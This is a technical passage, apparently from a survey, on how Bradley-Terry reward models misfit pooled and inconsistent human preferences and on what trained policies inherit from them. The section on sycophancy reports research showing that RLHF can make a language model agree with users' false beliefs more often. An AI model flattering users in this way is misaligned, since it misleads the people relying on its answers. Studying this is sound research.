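The Moral Machine experiment collected people's decisions about whom a runaway car should spare. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted these choices with a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each of which also allowed for some random answers. They found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, was nearly the opposite, favouring law-abiding people of high status,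 and the third had the remaining 15%. The method recovered up to four components well on artificial data, so three is within its tested range.

These percentages are shares of answers rather than of people. The mixture picks a component afresh for each comparison, so a quarter of people might always favour high status, or everyone might do so a quarter of the time. The three-component mixture also doesn't test fit for judgements of responses written by language models, since people may disagree more about whom to sacrifice than about which recipe is clearer.

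A much larger dataset contains little evidence about whether human preferences are transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. It reports how often AI judges' preferences were circular but gives no such figure for people. That figure would be meaningless for most of the data, because at least 1.2 million of the preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher vote score. These preferences always favour the higher score, so they cannot form a cycle, whatever the voters thought.

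AI raters are easier to test, because researchers can ask them about every pair as often as they like. Chawla and colleagues had seven language models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. In nearly all cases, they found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than any single ordering with shared noise could explain. The violations persisted when the team held the wording and order of presentation fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Conflicting values cannot fully explain the violations, because the models also violated transitivity when comparing the populations of cities. Jahan and colleagues found circular preferences in 4.7% of the triples that GPT-4o judged, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. AI raters are also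 sensitive to how the question is put. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant changes, such as a more assertive tone, reversed about 35% of AI judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. These results do not show that people are equally inconsistent, and tests on AI labels are a poor substitute for tests on human ones.

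### Limited attention as an explanation

If the Arena misfit is real, there are several possible causes. Pooled prompts and pooled raters can both produce it, and so can raters whose priorities change from pair to pair. Uneven attention, which came up earlier, is a fourth. Xing writes the log odds of a preference as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here Δ is the difference in value a rater would see after full consideration, β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a default leaning towards one response.

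The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of learning more against the effort it takes. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best strategy multiplies the difference in value by 1/κ, so attention falls as the effort rises. The default depends on what the rater expects before looking closely. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description, because the theory yields it exactly only once we fix the facts that the rater could discover.

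Under this model, an even split between two responses may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that raters rarely notice. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives the dose in the wrong unit. If few raters check the unit, the split will be close to 50 to 50, and Bradley-Terry will give the two answers nearly equal scores, even with more votes.

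Low attention also makes votes less informative. Suppose the true gap between two responses is one point, and we want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 votes when attention (β) is 1, and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

The model's flexibility makes it weak as an explanation of cyclic votes. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of true scores is compatible with any win rates. Even without defaults, and leaving ties aside, any scores that agree with the majority on every pair are compatible with the data if we choose the right attention for each pair. We therefore cannot show from votes alone that attention caused the misfit, and need to measure attention separately.

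Xing drew on a perception experiment in which 25 people judged, over 31,854 trials, which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. Some people were far more sensitive to this gap than others. The log odds rose by between 0.45 and 2.70 for each step in the gap, depending on the person. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. They therefore gave some information about the size of the gap, which a single choice barely did.

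Pooling people with such different sensitivities would make the model fail in the same way as mixing careful and careless raters. Suppose half the raters have the lowest sensitivity and half the highest, and A is one step above B and B is one step above C. The pool prefers A to B 77% of the time, and B to C equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, A should then beat C 92% of the time, but the pool prefers A only 85% of the time.

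The experiment shows that sensitivity can vary widely, but people judging angles may behave differently from people judging essays. Sensitivity also reflects eyesight and effort, not only attention. If attention explains the misfit in the Arena data, the misfit should be greater where answers are harder to evaluate. Xing found that the cyclic share exceeded chance most on coding prompts (8.1% against an expected 4.5%), but the result was not significant (p = 0.088). Creative prompts showed a smaller excess and mathematical prompts none, although mathematics can be hard to check too. Coding prompts may also differ more among themselves, in which case pooling them would produce the same pattern.

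### Raters who change their answers

Another possibility is that some raters have no settled preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions despite having no real opinion, or formed one on the spot. It distinguishes both kinds of answer from genuine preferences and from measurement failures, such as a misread question.

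The team searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who had judged similar material more than once. Both datasets contain ratings on a 100-point scale, not comparisons. The team counted two ratings of similar material by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
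| Median rate per rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PRISM, the median rater's rate of inconsistency was much higher than the rate across all pairs, which could happen if a few consistent raters contributed many pairs. One rater gave the same simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The team examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and language model were identical. They attributed 25 to raters having no real attitude and 14 to raters making up preferences on the spot. Because the team selected these cases for being inconsistent, these counts do not measure how often people change their ratings of identical text.

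The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% overstates the problem because it includes prompts that differed in how harmful they were, which raters may have had good reason to score differently. Clearer evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent in meaning, where 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

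Inattention may explain some of this inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. It also depended on wording and content, so it was not purely random. Demographic and psychological traits did little to explain which raters were inconsistent, so it is hard to screen them out in advance.

The inconsistent half of PluriHarms raters also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The team reads this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But the scale could produce part of the effect, because the ratings of someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never differ by 15 points, so that rater will look both strict and consistent.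 The team leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Bradley-Terry can still hold when ratings are unstable. The model treats choices as probabilistic, so a rater who prefers A 75% of the time should choose B the other 25%. A rater in a generous mood may also add 20 points to every response without changing which one wins. The model fails when instability varies between pairs in a way that one set of scores cannot fit, as can happen if raters judge A against B carefully but guess between A and C. Ratings of single items cannot show how often that happens.

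The evidence does not show how much each of these causes contributes to the Arena misfit. Differences between raters are well documented, and differences between prompts are hard to avoid in such data, so both probably contribute. To find out whether attention or instability also contributes, researchers would need repeated judgements of the same responses by identifiable raters, preferably with the time each judgement took.

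### A test on complete rankings

The CoVal dataset could support a better test, because many people ranked the same four responses to each prompt. Holding the prompt fixed removes the main problem with the Arena votes. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom per prompt after fitting the model.

Each prompt has far too few rankings for the chi-squared approximation. About 1,000 people saw up to 20 prompts each, and the cleaned dataset has 986 prompts, so the average prompt has at most about 20 rankings. Most of the 24 possible orders will therefore appear once or never. An analyst would have to add up G over all the prompts and use simulation to find the total that chance would produce.

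Scores fitted to so few rankings tend to be too far apart, because some of the wins behind them were luck. Artificial raters simulated from those scores will therefore agree with one another too often. Before trusting the test, the analyst should check that it does not reject the model too often on artificial data that truly follow Plackett-Luce. Running it on artificial data with a known misfit would then show how large a misfit must be for the test to detect it.

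A more focused test doesn't require fitted scores. Under Plackett-Luce, whether a rater puts A above B is independent of whether the same rater puts C above D, because the two choices involve separate responses. Lasting differences in taste between raters break this independence. Suppose A and C are long, and B and D are short. Half the raters give long responses a weight of 9 and short ones a weight of 1, while the other half do the reverse. Across all raters, each pair splits 50 to 50, but a rater's two choices favour the same length 82% of the time, compared with the 50% predicted by a single model.

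Even one prompt could reveal a division that sharp. With 17 raters, we would expect about 14 to choose the same length both times, compared with 8 or 9 under the single model. Under that model, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. Detecting milder differences would require combining many prompts and matching their responses by a shared feature, such as length, so that the effects do not cancel.

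Because each participant ranked responses to several prompts, the data could also help to separate the explanations. If a rater who favours long responses on one prompt also favours them on others, the cause is probably a lasting taste. If the pattern appears within prompts but does not carry over to others, it may reflect a passing mood or a particular reading of the prompt. CoVal's prompts are contentious, so any misfit would probably be larger than on everyday requests.

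## What a single score means when the model is wrong

A Bradley-Terry fit produces scores even if the data fail every test described so far. Those scores no longer reproduce the raters' win rates, so we need another explanation of what they measure.

### The closest fit

With unlimited data, Pukdee and colleagues prove, training on pairs amounts to choosing the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} \rho_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij}\bigr).$$

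Here ρ is the share of all comparisons that are between responses i and j, p is the true rate at which raters prefer i to j, and q is the rate that the scores predict. KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far a policy had moved from its start. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The fitted scores therefore bring the predicted rates as close as possible to the true rates on average, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it.

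If the Bradley-Terry model is true, one set of scores fits every pair with zero error, and how often raters saw each pair does not affect the answer. If the model is false, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, so the best compromise depends on which pairs raters saw most often.

### A majority favourite in second place

Xing gives an example in which the compromise reverses a majority. The log odds are e for A over B, e for A over C, and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. The majority preference in each pair therefore agrees with the order A, B, C. In Xing's account that order is also the true one, because the responses have qualities of 2, 1 and 0, but raters are ten times as attentive when they compare B with C as when they compare A with C.

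When all the log odds are close to zero, the best fit is approximately the one that minimises

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} \rho_{ij}\,\bigl(\ell_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\bigr)^2,$$

where ℓ is the log odds of preferring i to j and s is a score. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds are e, 5e and −e, which gives a cycle sum of 5e. Scores can only produce a sum of zero. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fit removes the excess by subtracting a third of it, 5e/3, from each step. A's lead of e over B becomes a deficit of 2e/3. With C at zero, the scores are 10e/3 for B and 8e/3 for A, so B comes first.

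The reversal also occurs when e is not tiny. With e at 0.4, the exact best fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C zero.

| Preference | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

B beats C by a wide margin, so fitting that result requires a large gap between their scores. If A's score were higher than B's, the model would predict that A beats C even more often than B does, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Moving A just below B reduces that error, but the model then wrongly predicts that B beats A more often than not.

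Other mixtures of comparisons lead to other scores. The table applies Xing's least-squares formula to the same preferences.

| Pairs that raters compare | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 8e/3 | 10e/3 | 0 |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 3e | 3e | 0 |
| A–B four times as often as each other pair | 29e/9 | 25e/9 | 0 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 6e | 5e | 0 |
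| Only A–C and B–C | e | 5e | 0 |
| Only A–B and A–C | e | 0 | 0 |

In each of the last three rows one pair is missing, so the comparisons contain no loop and the scores fit them perfectly. Even so, A scores e higher than B in two of these rows and 4e lower in the other. In the last row B and C have the same score, although raters who compared them would strongly prefer B.

Developers whose data contain loops can check the Bradley-Terry model by refitting it with more weight on some pairs. If the model is true, the scores should change only by chance.

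### Why average win rates set the order

When raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores have the same order as the average win rates, so we can find that order without fitting the model. With e at 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 64% and C wins 26%, so B has the highest score, followed by A and then C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens under certain conditions. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

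At the best fit, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response y,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_y-s_z)}} = \sum_{z \neq y} p_{yz}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y if it meets every other response once, and the right side is the number that raters' preferences imply. Adding half a win to both sides, as if y had also drawn against itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the score for every response. The response with more wins implied by raters' preferences must therefore have the higher score.

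The theorem has four conditions:

- There are enough comparisons to know every win rate exactly.
- Every pair of responses is equally likely to come up.
- The model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- Training adds a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a single finite best fit.

The penalty does not change the order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a multiple of the response's own score to the left side, which still rises with the score.

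When some pairs are compared more often than others, an item can have a higher win rate than another but a lower score. For example, if raters compare A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C, A could win 60% of its comparisons and B 64%, yet A would get the higher score. A faced only B, while half of B's comparisons were against the much weaker C, and the model adjusts for that difference.

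Halpern and colleagues give a version that allows some pairs to be compared more often than others. If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same source, the fit orders responses by their chance of beating a random draw from that source, counting a draw of the same response as a tie. In the running example, suppose A and B each make up 45% of the draws and C makes up 10%. A now beats a random draw 55% of the time and B 49%, so A comes first. The responses usually come from a language model, so the order depends partly on what that model tends to write.

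The Borda count also explains how a fitted score treats strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each rater assigns fixed values to the responses and always picks the higher one, a response's Borda count is its average percentile, roughly the share of responses a rater values less, averaged over raters. The size of the gap between a rater's values for two responses therefore affects the Borda count only through the number of other responses the rater places between them.

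In the Pell Grant example, poorer students gain far more from the information than richer students lose. If a poorer student ranks the response containing it top and a richer one ranks it bottom, their rankings cancel out, whereas averaging the values would favour the poorer student. Scoring by rankings and averaging values give the same order if the raters' deviations from the average value are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Without that condition, the two orders can differ even if every majority prefers the response with the higher average value.

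### When scores depend on shared features

A real reward model cannot set each response's score independently, because it computes all scores from the text with one set of parameters, so raising one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This resembles a neural network in which developers train only the last layer. Each rater's score is also a weighted sum of the same features, but with that rater's own weights.

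Ge and colleagues test the fitted scores against two requirements from voting theory. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires one response to score higher than another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to rank every pair of responses as the majority does, if some choice of weights can produce such a ranking.

With unrestricted scores and equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry satisfies unanimity for raters with fixed rankings. If everyone ranks A above B, A beats every other response at least as often as B does, and it also beats B, so A has the higher Borda count and therefore the higher score. Majority consistency fails even in this setting, as the running example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that both requirements can fail when scores are linear, under the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

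Their construction uses six responses, arranged as three pairs of near-copies. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that one near-copy is enough. A smaller example of this kind has four new responses and two features. 60% of raters give both features a weight of 1. The other 40% give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second. All raters compare every pair and choose the response they value more.

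| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.31 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.002, 0.003) | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.00006 |

Every rater prefers D to C, but the fitted model gives C the higher score. The majority's order is A, B, D, C, and weights of 1 and 1 would reproduce it. The fitted weights are about 0.20 and 0.11, which give the order A, B, C, D.

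The model uses these two weights to predict all six pairs. Five of the pairs split 60 to 40 and have large feature differences, so they largely determine the weights. Putting D above C would require the second weight to be more than two-thirds of the first. That would worsen the predictions for the other pairs and barely improve the prediction for C and D, whose features are almost identical.

When raters disagree, the fit penalises large score gaps, because they make confident predictions that some raters contradict. This limits the size of the weights, which Hollender and Kraiczy compare to a limited budget. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, have the most influence on how the fit distributes the weight.

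The reversal in this example is tiny. With a gap of 0.00006, the model predicts an almost even split between C and D, so its main error is missing that the raters' preference is unanimous. The reversal also disappears if D is ten times as far from C, at (−0.02, 0.03). It requires two responses that have almost identical features but are clearly different to every rater. Two medical answers that differ only in the unit of a dose might be an example. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the last layer, which could let the model learn to separate such answers. The theorem for fixed features does not cover that case.

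Replacing individual judgements with majority labels only partly solves the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that it restores majority consistency for linear scores, but that no linear method that uses only which response each majority prefers can guarantee unanimity.

### Principles as voters

Hundreds of raters rarely agree completely, which limits how often a failure of unanimity could matter. Hollender and Kraiczy interpret the result more practically by treating principles, rather than raters, as the voters. If the only principles are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, one response may easily be better than another on all three, yet a fitted linear score can still rank it lower.

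Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. It can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the network's parameters have a suitable finite limit. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

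The examples in these proofs need more responses as the model gets larger. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For a network with 100 hidden units, it uses about 1.5 million responses, all compared with one another. Smaller examples may exist, but these proofs do not show that large reward models make such errors on ordinary data.

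Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions under which linear scores do respect unanimity. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows have equal lengths and point in all directions equally often, and at least two voters weight the features differently, then any best fit respects unanimity, even for pairs that never appeared in the data.

To see why, suppose the fitted weights rank some pair in the opposite order to every voter. Rotating the weights towards the direction the voters prefer for that pair, without changing their overall size, can bring them closer to every voter's weights at once. With perfectly even data, being closer to a voter's weights always means a smaller loss on that voter's comparisons, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

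Developers can make the arrows equal in length by rescaling them before they calculate the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, because the features of a language model can have thousands of dimensions. It may require new comparisons as well as new weights for the old ones. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths differ, since Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-dimensional example in which unanimity still fails.

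Majority consistency can fail even under the ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, it requires the model to adopt the first set's order entirely. A change of two percentage points would then switch the model to the second set's order. Developers may prefer scores that move gradually between the two.

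### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda count averages over whichever responses are in the dataset, so adding a copy of one of them can change the order of the rest. Procaccia and colleagues show this with three groups of raters, each of which follows Bradley-Terry with the weights below.

| Share of raters | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
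| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

On average, A wins 54% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 46%, so A gets the highest score. Adding an exact copy of C puts B first, even though no rater's preferences have changed. B usually beats C and A usually loses to it, so the copy raises B's average to 55% and lowers A's to 51%.

The majorities in this example form a cycle, but the effect can occur without one. In the running example, B came first even though a majority preferred A to B. Adding a copy of A moves A into first place, with an average of 56.6% to B's 56.1%, because B's average now includes its comparison with A twice.

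This effect differs from that of the near-duplicate stories discussed earlier, which split the vote when raters named a single favourite, because here raters compare only two responses at a time. It is also a symptom of misfit. If a single Bradley-Terry model described the pooled preferences, every mixture of comparisons would lead to the same scores, so adding copies would not change them.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on generated text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained neural networks as reward models on two datasets, one of which contained extra near-copies. Answers about romance received the highest average reward when the dataset lacked the extra copies, but answers about art did when it included them.

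The team's remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-copies split a region between them, so together they count about as much as a single response. The team proved that, with these weights, small differences between copies cause only small changes in the scores, provided that raters value similar responses similarly. In the Paris test, adding the copies barely changed the average rewards. Developers still have to decide how to measure similarity, and a one-word difference between two answers can be trivial or crucial.

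The Paris test shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but not how common it is, because the raters were simulated and the team created the imbalance deliberately. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to the prompt might be more balanced, and that the effect depends on what raters prefer.

### Mistake or compromise

Whether the fit makes a mistake in the running example depends on why raters chose as they did. In Xing's version everyone would prefer A after careful thought, so putting B first is an error. But the same win rates of 60%, 60% and 88% could come from raters with firm and different rankings:

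| Ranking | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 54% |
| A, C, B | 6% |
| B, C, A | 34% |
| C, B, A | 6% |

A is ranked first by 60% of these raters but last by the other 40%. Only 6% rank B last. A developer who wants a response that almost everyone can accept has good reason to choose B. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that favours this kind of broad acceptability over the intense support of a narrower majority. The developer cannot tell from the win rates which of the two situations holds.

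The same tendency can favour bland responses. Suppose raters rank five stories. Everyone ranks a plain one second, while half rank a vivid one first and half rank it last. The plain story wins 75% of its comparisons and the vivid one 50%. Favouring the plain response may be sensible for a default answer to a medical question but disappointing for a poem.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 54% who rank A, B, C pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop from 64% to 37% and their favourite, A, would come first. Hired raters may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

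How often the fit contradicts a majority depends on how large the misfit is and how narrow the majority is. In the running example, with e small, the part of the log odds that no scores can reproduce accounts for 31% of their sum of squares. In the Chatbot Arena votes that share was 4.2%, and chance could explain much of it, though those votes pool many prompts. A misfit as large as the one in the running example may therefore be unusual.

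Close majorities are easier for the model to overturn. Suppose raters prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 73.1% and B to C 78.6%. The model can now reproduce all but about 2% of the squared log odds, but B's average win rate is slightly higher than A's, and the fit still puts B first.

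## What the trained language model inherits

Users see the responses of the policy trained on a reward model's scores, not the scores themselves. If one response scores slightly higher than another, training can make the policy write it far more often.

### From a narrow majority to a dominant response

Suppose 55% of raters prefer response A to response B. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this split puts A's score 0.20 above B's. By the earlier formula for the best policy, the odds of writing A rather than B become

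$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model writes both responses equally often and β is 0.1, the policy's odds of writing A are 1.22 to the tenth power, or 7.4 to 1, so it writes A 88% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this power rule and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

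| Raters who prefer A | Policy writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Errors in the scores grow in the same way. In the previous section's main example, 60% of raters preferred A to B, but the fitted model put B ahead by 0.12 points. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy writes B about 77% of the time and A about 23%. If the score gap had matched the raters' 60% preference, the policy would have written A 98% of the time.

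The penalty limits these shifts, but unevenly. Moving all the probability to a response that had starting probability q incurs a penalty of β log(1/q). With β at 0.1, that is 0.07 points for a response the starting model writes half the time, and 1.4 points for one it writes once in a million. The penalty therefore limits shifts towards rare responses far more than shifts from a minority's favourite to a common rival. It does protect the minority's favourite if that response was much more common than its rival to begin with. If the starting model writes B 90% of the time, the 55% majority for A raises A's share only from 10% to 45%.

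*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes errors that can shrink with more data from a gap that the objective creates, which can remain however much data there is. It also notes that the best policy need not be more concentrated than people's responses. Whether it is depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses used for comparison.

Concentration can be useful. If 55% of raters prefer the correct answer and the rest made a mistake, a policy that writes the correct answer 88% of the time is better than one that reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this and note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data may be random error. But concentration also removes useful variety. If 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, a policy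 with β at 0.1 uses the second technique only about once in 59 attempts, even on a problem that requires it.

Slocum and colleagues trace the concentration to the penalty, which gives the same weight to writing text that is unlikely under the starting model and to losing variety. They propose weighting the two separately. If the weight on losing variety is 1, a 55-45 split among raters can produce a 55-45 split in the policy. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way, settings between the usual one and full proportionality worked best, possibly because some of the disagreement was noise. Their method reduces the effect of a score gap but cannot correct a gap in the wrong direction.

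### When training spreads an unwanted trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a trait more common. Their main example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for responses that agree and 0 for those that correct the user. At the exact optimum, the rate of agreement changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right),$$

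where Z is the normalising constant from the formula for the best policy. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. If the starting model agrees 10% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.20 higher because 55% of raters like being agreed with, agreement rises to 45% when β is 0.1. A starting model that never agrees with the false belief has nothing to amplify.

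Comparing ordinary average rewards can mislead, because the average of an exponential depends heavily on the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 1% score 1. Agreement has the lower average reward, and with β at 1 its share of responses falls from 10% to about 6.5%. With β at 0.1, its share rises to 96%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses that score 1. A reward model can therefore rank types of response correctly on average and still produce a policy that favours the wrong type.

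Shapira and colleagues also analysed best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. It has the same weakness, since a larger N selects more strongly for whatever is common among top-scored responses. In their computational experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested.

These formulas assume that training reaches the exact optimum for a fixed reward, but real training only approximates it. Earlier experiments still suggest that the concern applies in practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews work in which optimising against an imperfect reward model made true performance worse, and later work that found related problems in direct preference optimization.

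### The average score as a target

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for several types of user should maximise their average score, which gives a standard for judging what a policy has lost. They choose the average because choices reveal only the differences between a person's scores. Suppose one type scores A at 3 and B at 0, and another scores A at 1 and B at 2. A rule that maximises the lowest score would choose A, whose lowest score is 1. Adding 5 to both of the first type's scores changes none of that type's choices, but B now has the higher minimum, so the rule switches to B. A has the higher average both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem.

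The argument establishes which targets can be defined from choices, but it doesn't settle which target is fair. The scores are log odds, so a type that chooses very consistently has large score gaps and therefore more influence on the average than a type that often wavers. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of target is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

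Standard training can miss this target even when one Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices perfectly. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of rater judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The pool prefers the medium summary to each of the others 50.3% of the time and splits evenly between short and long. One set of scores reproduces all three rates, with the medium summary scoring 0.013 higher than the other two. If the starting model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.1, standard training produces a policy that writes medium summaries 36% of the time, while the policy that maximises the penalised average score writes them less than 2% of the time. Under the second policy,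 though, people of the first two types get either a summary they love or one they dislike, and people of the third type nearly always get a short or long summary, which they like less.

As explained earlier, anonymous comparisons are not enough to estimate the average reliably. The simplest information to add is which judgements came from the same rater. If a rater prefers A to B with probability p and judges the pair twice independently, both answers favour A with probability p². Averaging p² over raters and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p between raters. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimization, because disagreement pulls win rates towards 50% and makes score gaps look too small. The correction is approximate because it replaces the curve that converts score gaps to win rates with the first terms of a series.

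An exact answer is possible if every type judges every pair. The probability that all types prefer A, divided by the probability that all prefer B, is

$$\prod_u \frac{P_u(A\succ B)}{P_u(B\succ A)}=e^{\sum_u (s_u(A)-s_u(B))},$$

where u runs over the types. The log odds among unanimous judgements are therefore the number of types times the average score gap. A method that trains only on unanimous pairs converges on the right policy, but it throws away the rest. Three types that are indifferent between two responses agree by chance a quarter of the time, and ten such types agree only 0.2% of the time.

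Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, a direct training loss of the kind they study can converge on the right policy only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. To use all the data, a developer can accept an approximate answer, or first train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

Pooling different raters' labels reduced accuracy modestly in a test with Meta's Llama-3-8B. The team relabelled Anthropic's data using three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Standard training on the anonymous labels produced a reward model that agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and a directly trained policy that agreed on 67.4%. Training on unanimous labels, obtained by repeatedly sampling the three types' answers to each pair until they agreed, raised these figures to 93.9% and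 71.7%. Collecting such labels from real people would be expensive. Under either method, the policy's agreement rate was about 22 points below the reward model's, a far larger gap than the four points lost to pooling.

### How much utility the policy can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the loss can get. They suppose that each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with log odds equal to γ times the difference in utility. The distortion of a training method is

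$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

for the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. When the policy must stay within a set distance of the starting model, the best achievable utility is that of the best policy within the same distance.

The bounds depend on one quantity,

$$F=\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}.$$

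If users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, γ is 4.6 and F is about 2.34. Nash-based training searches for a policy that no permitted alternative beats more than half the time. No method can do better than this when each user gives one comparison.

| Method | Policy may move any distance | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least F | at least F |
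| Nash-based training | F | F |
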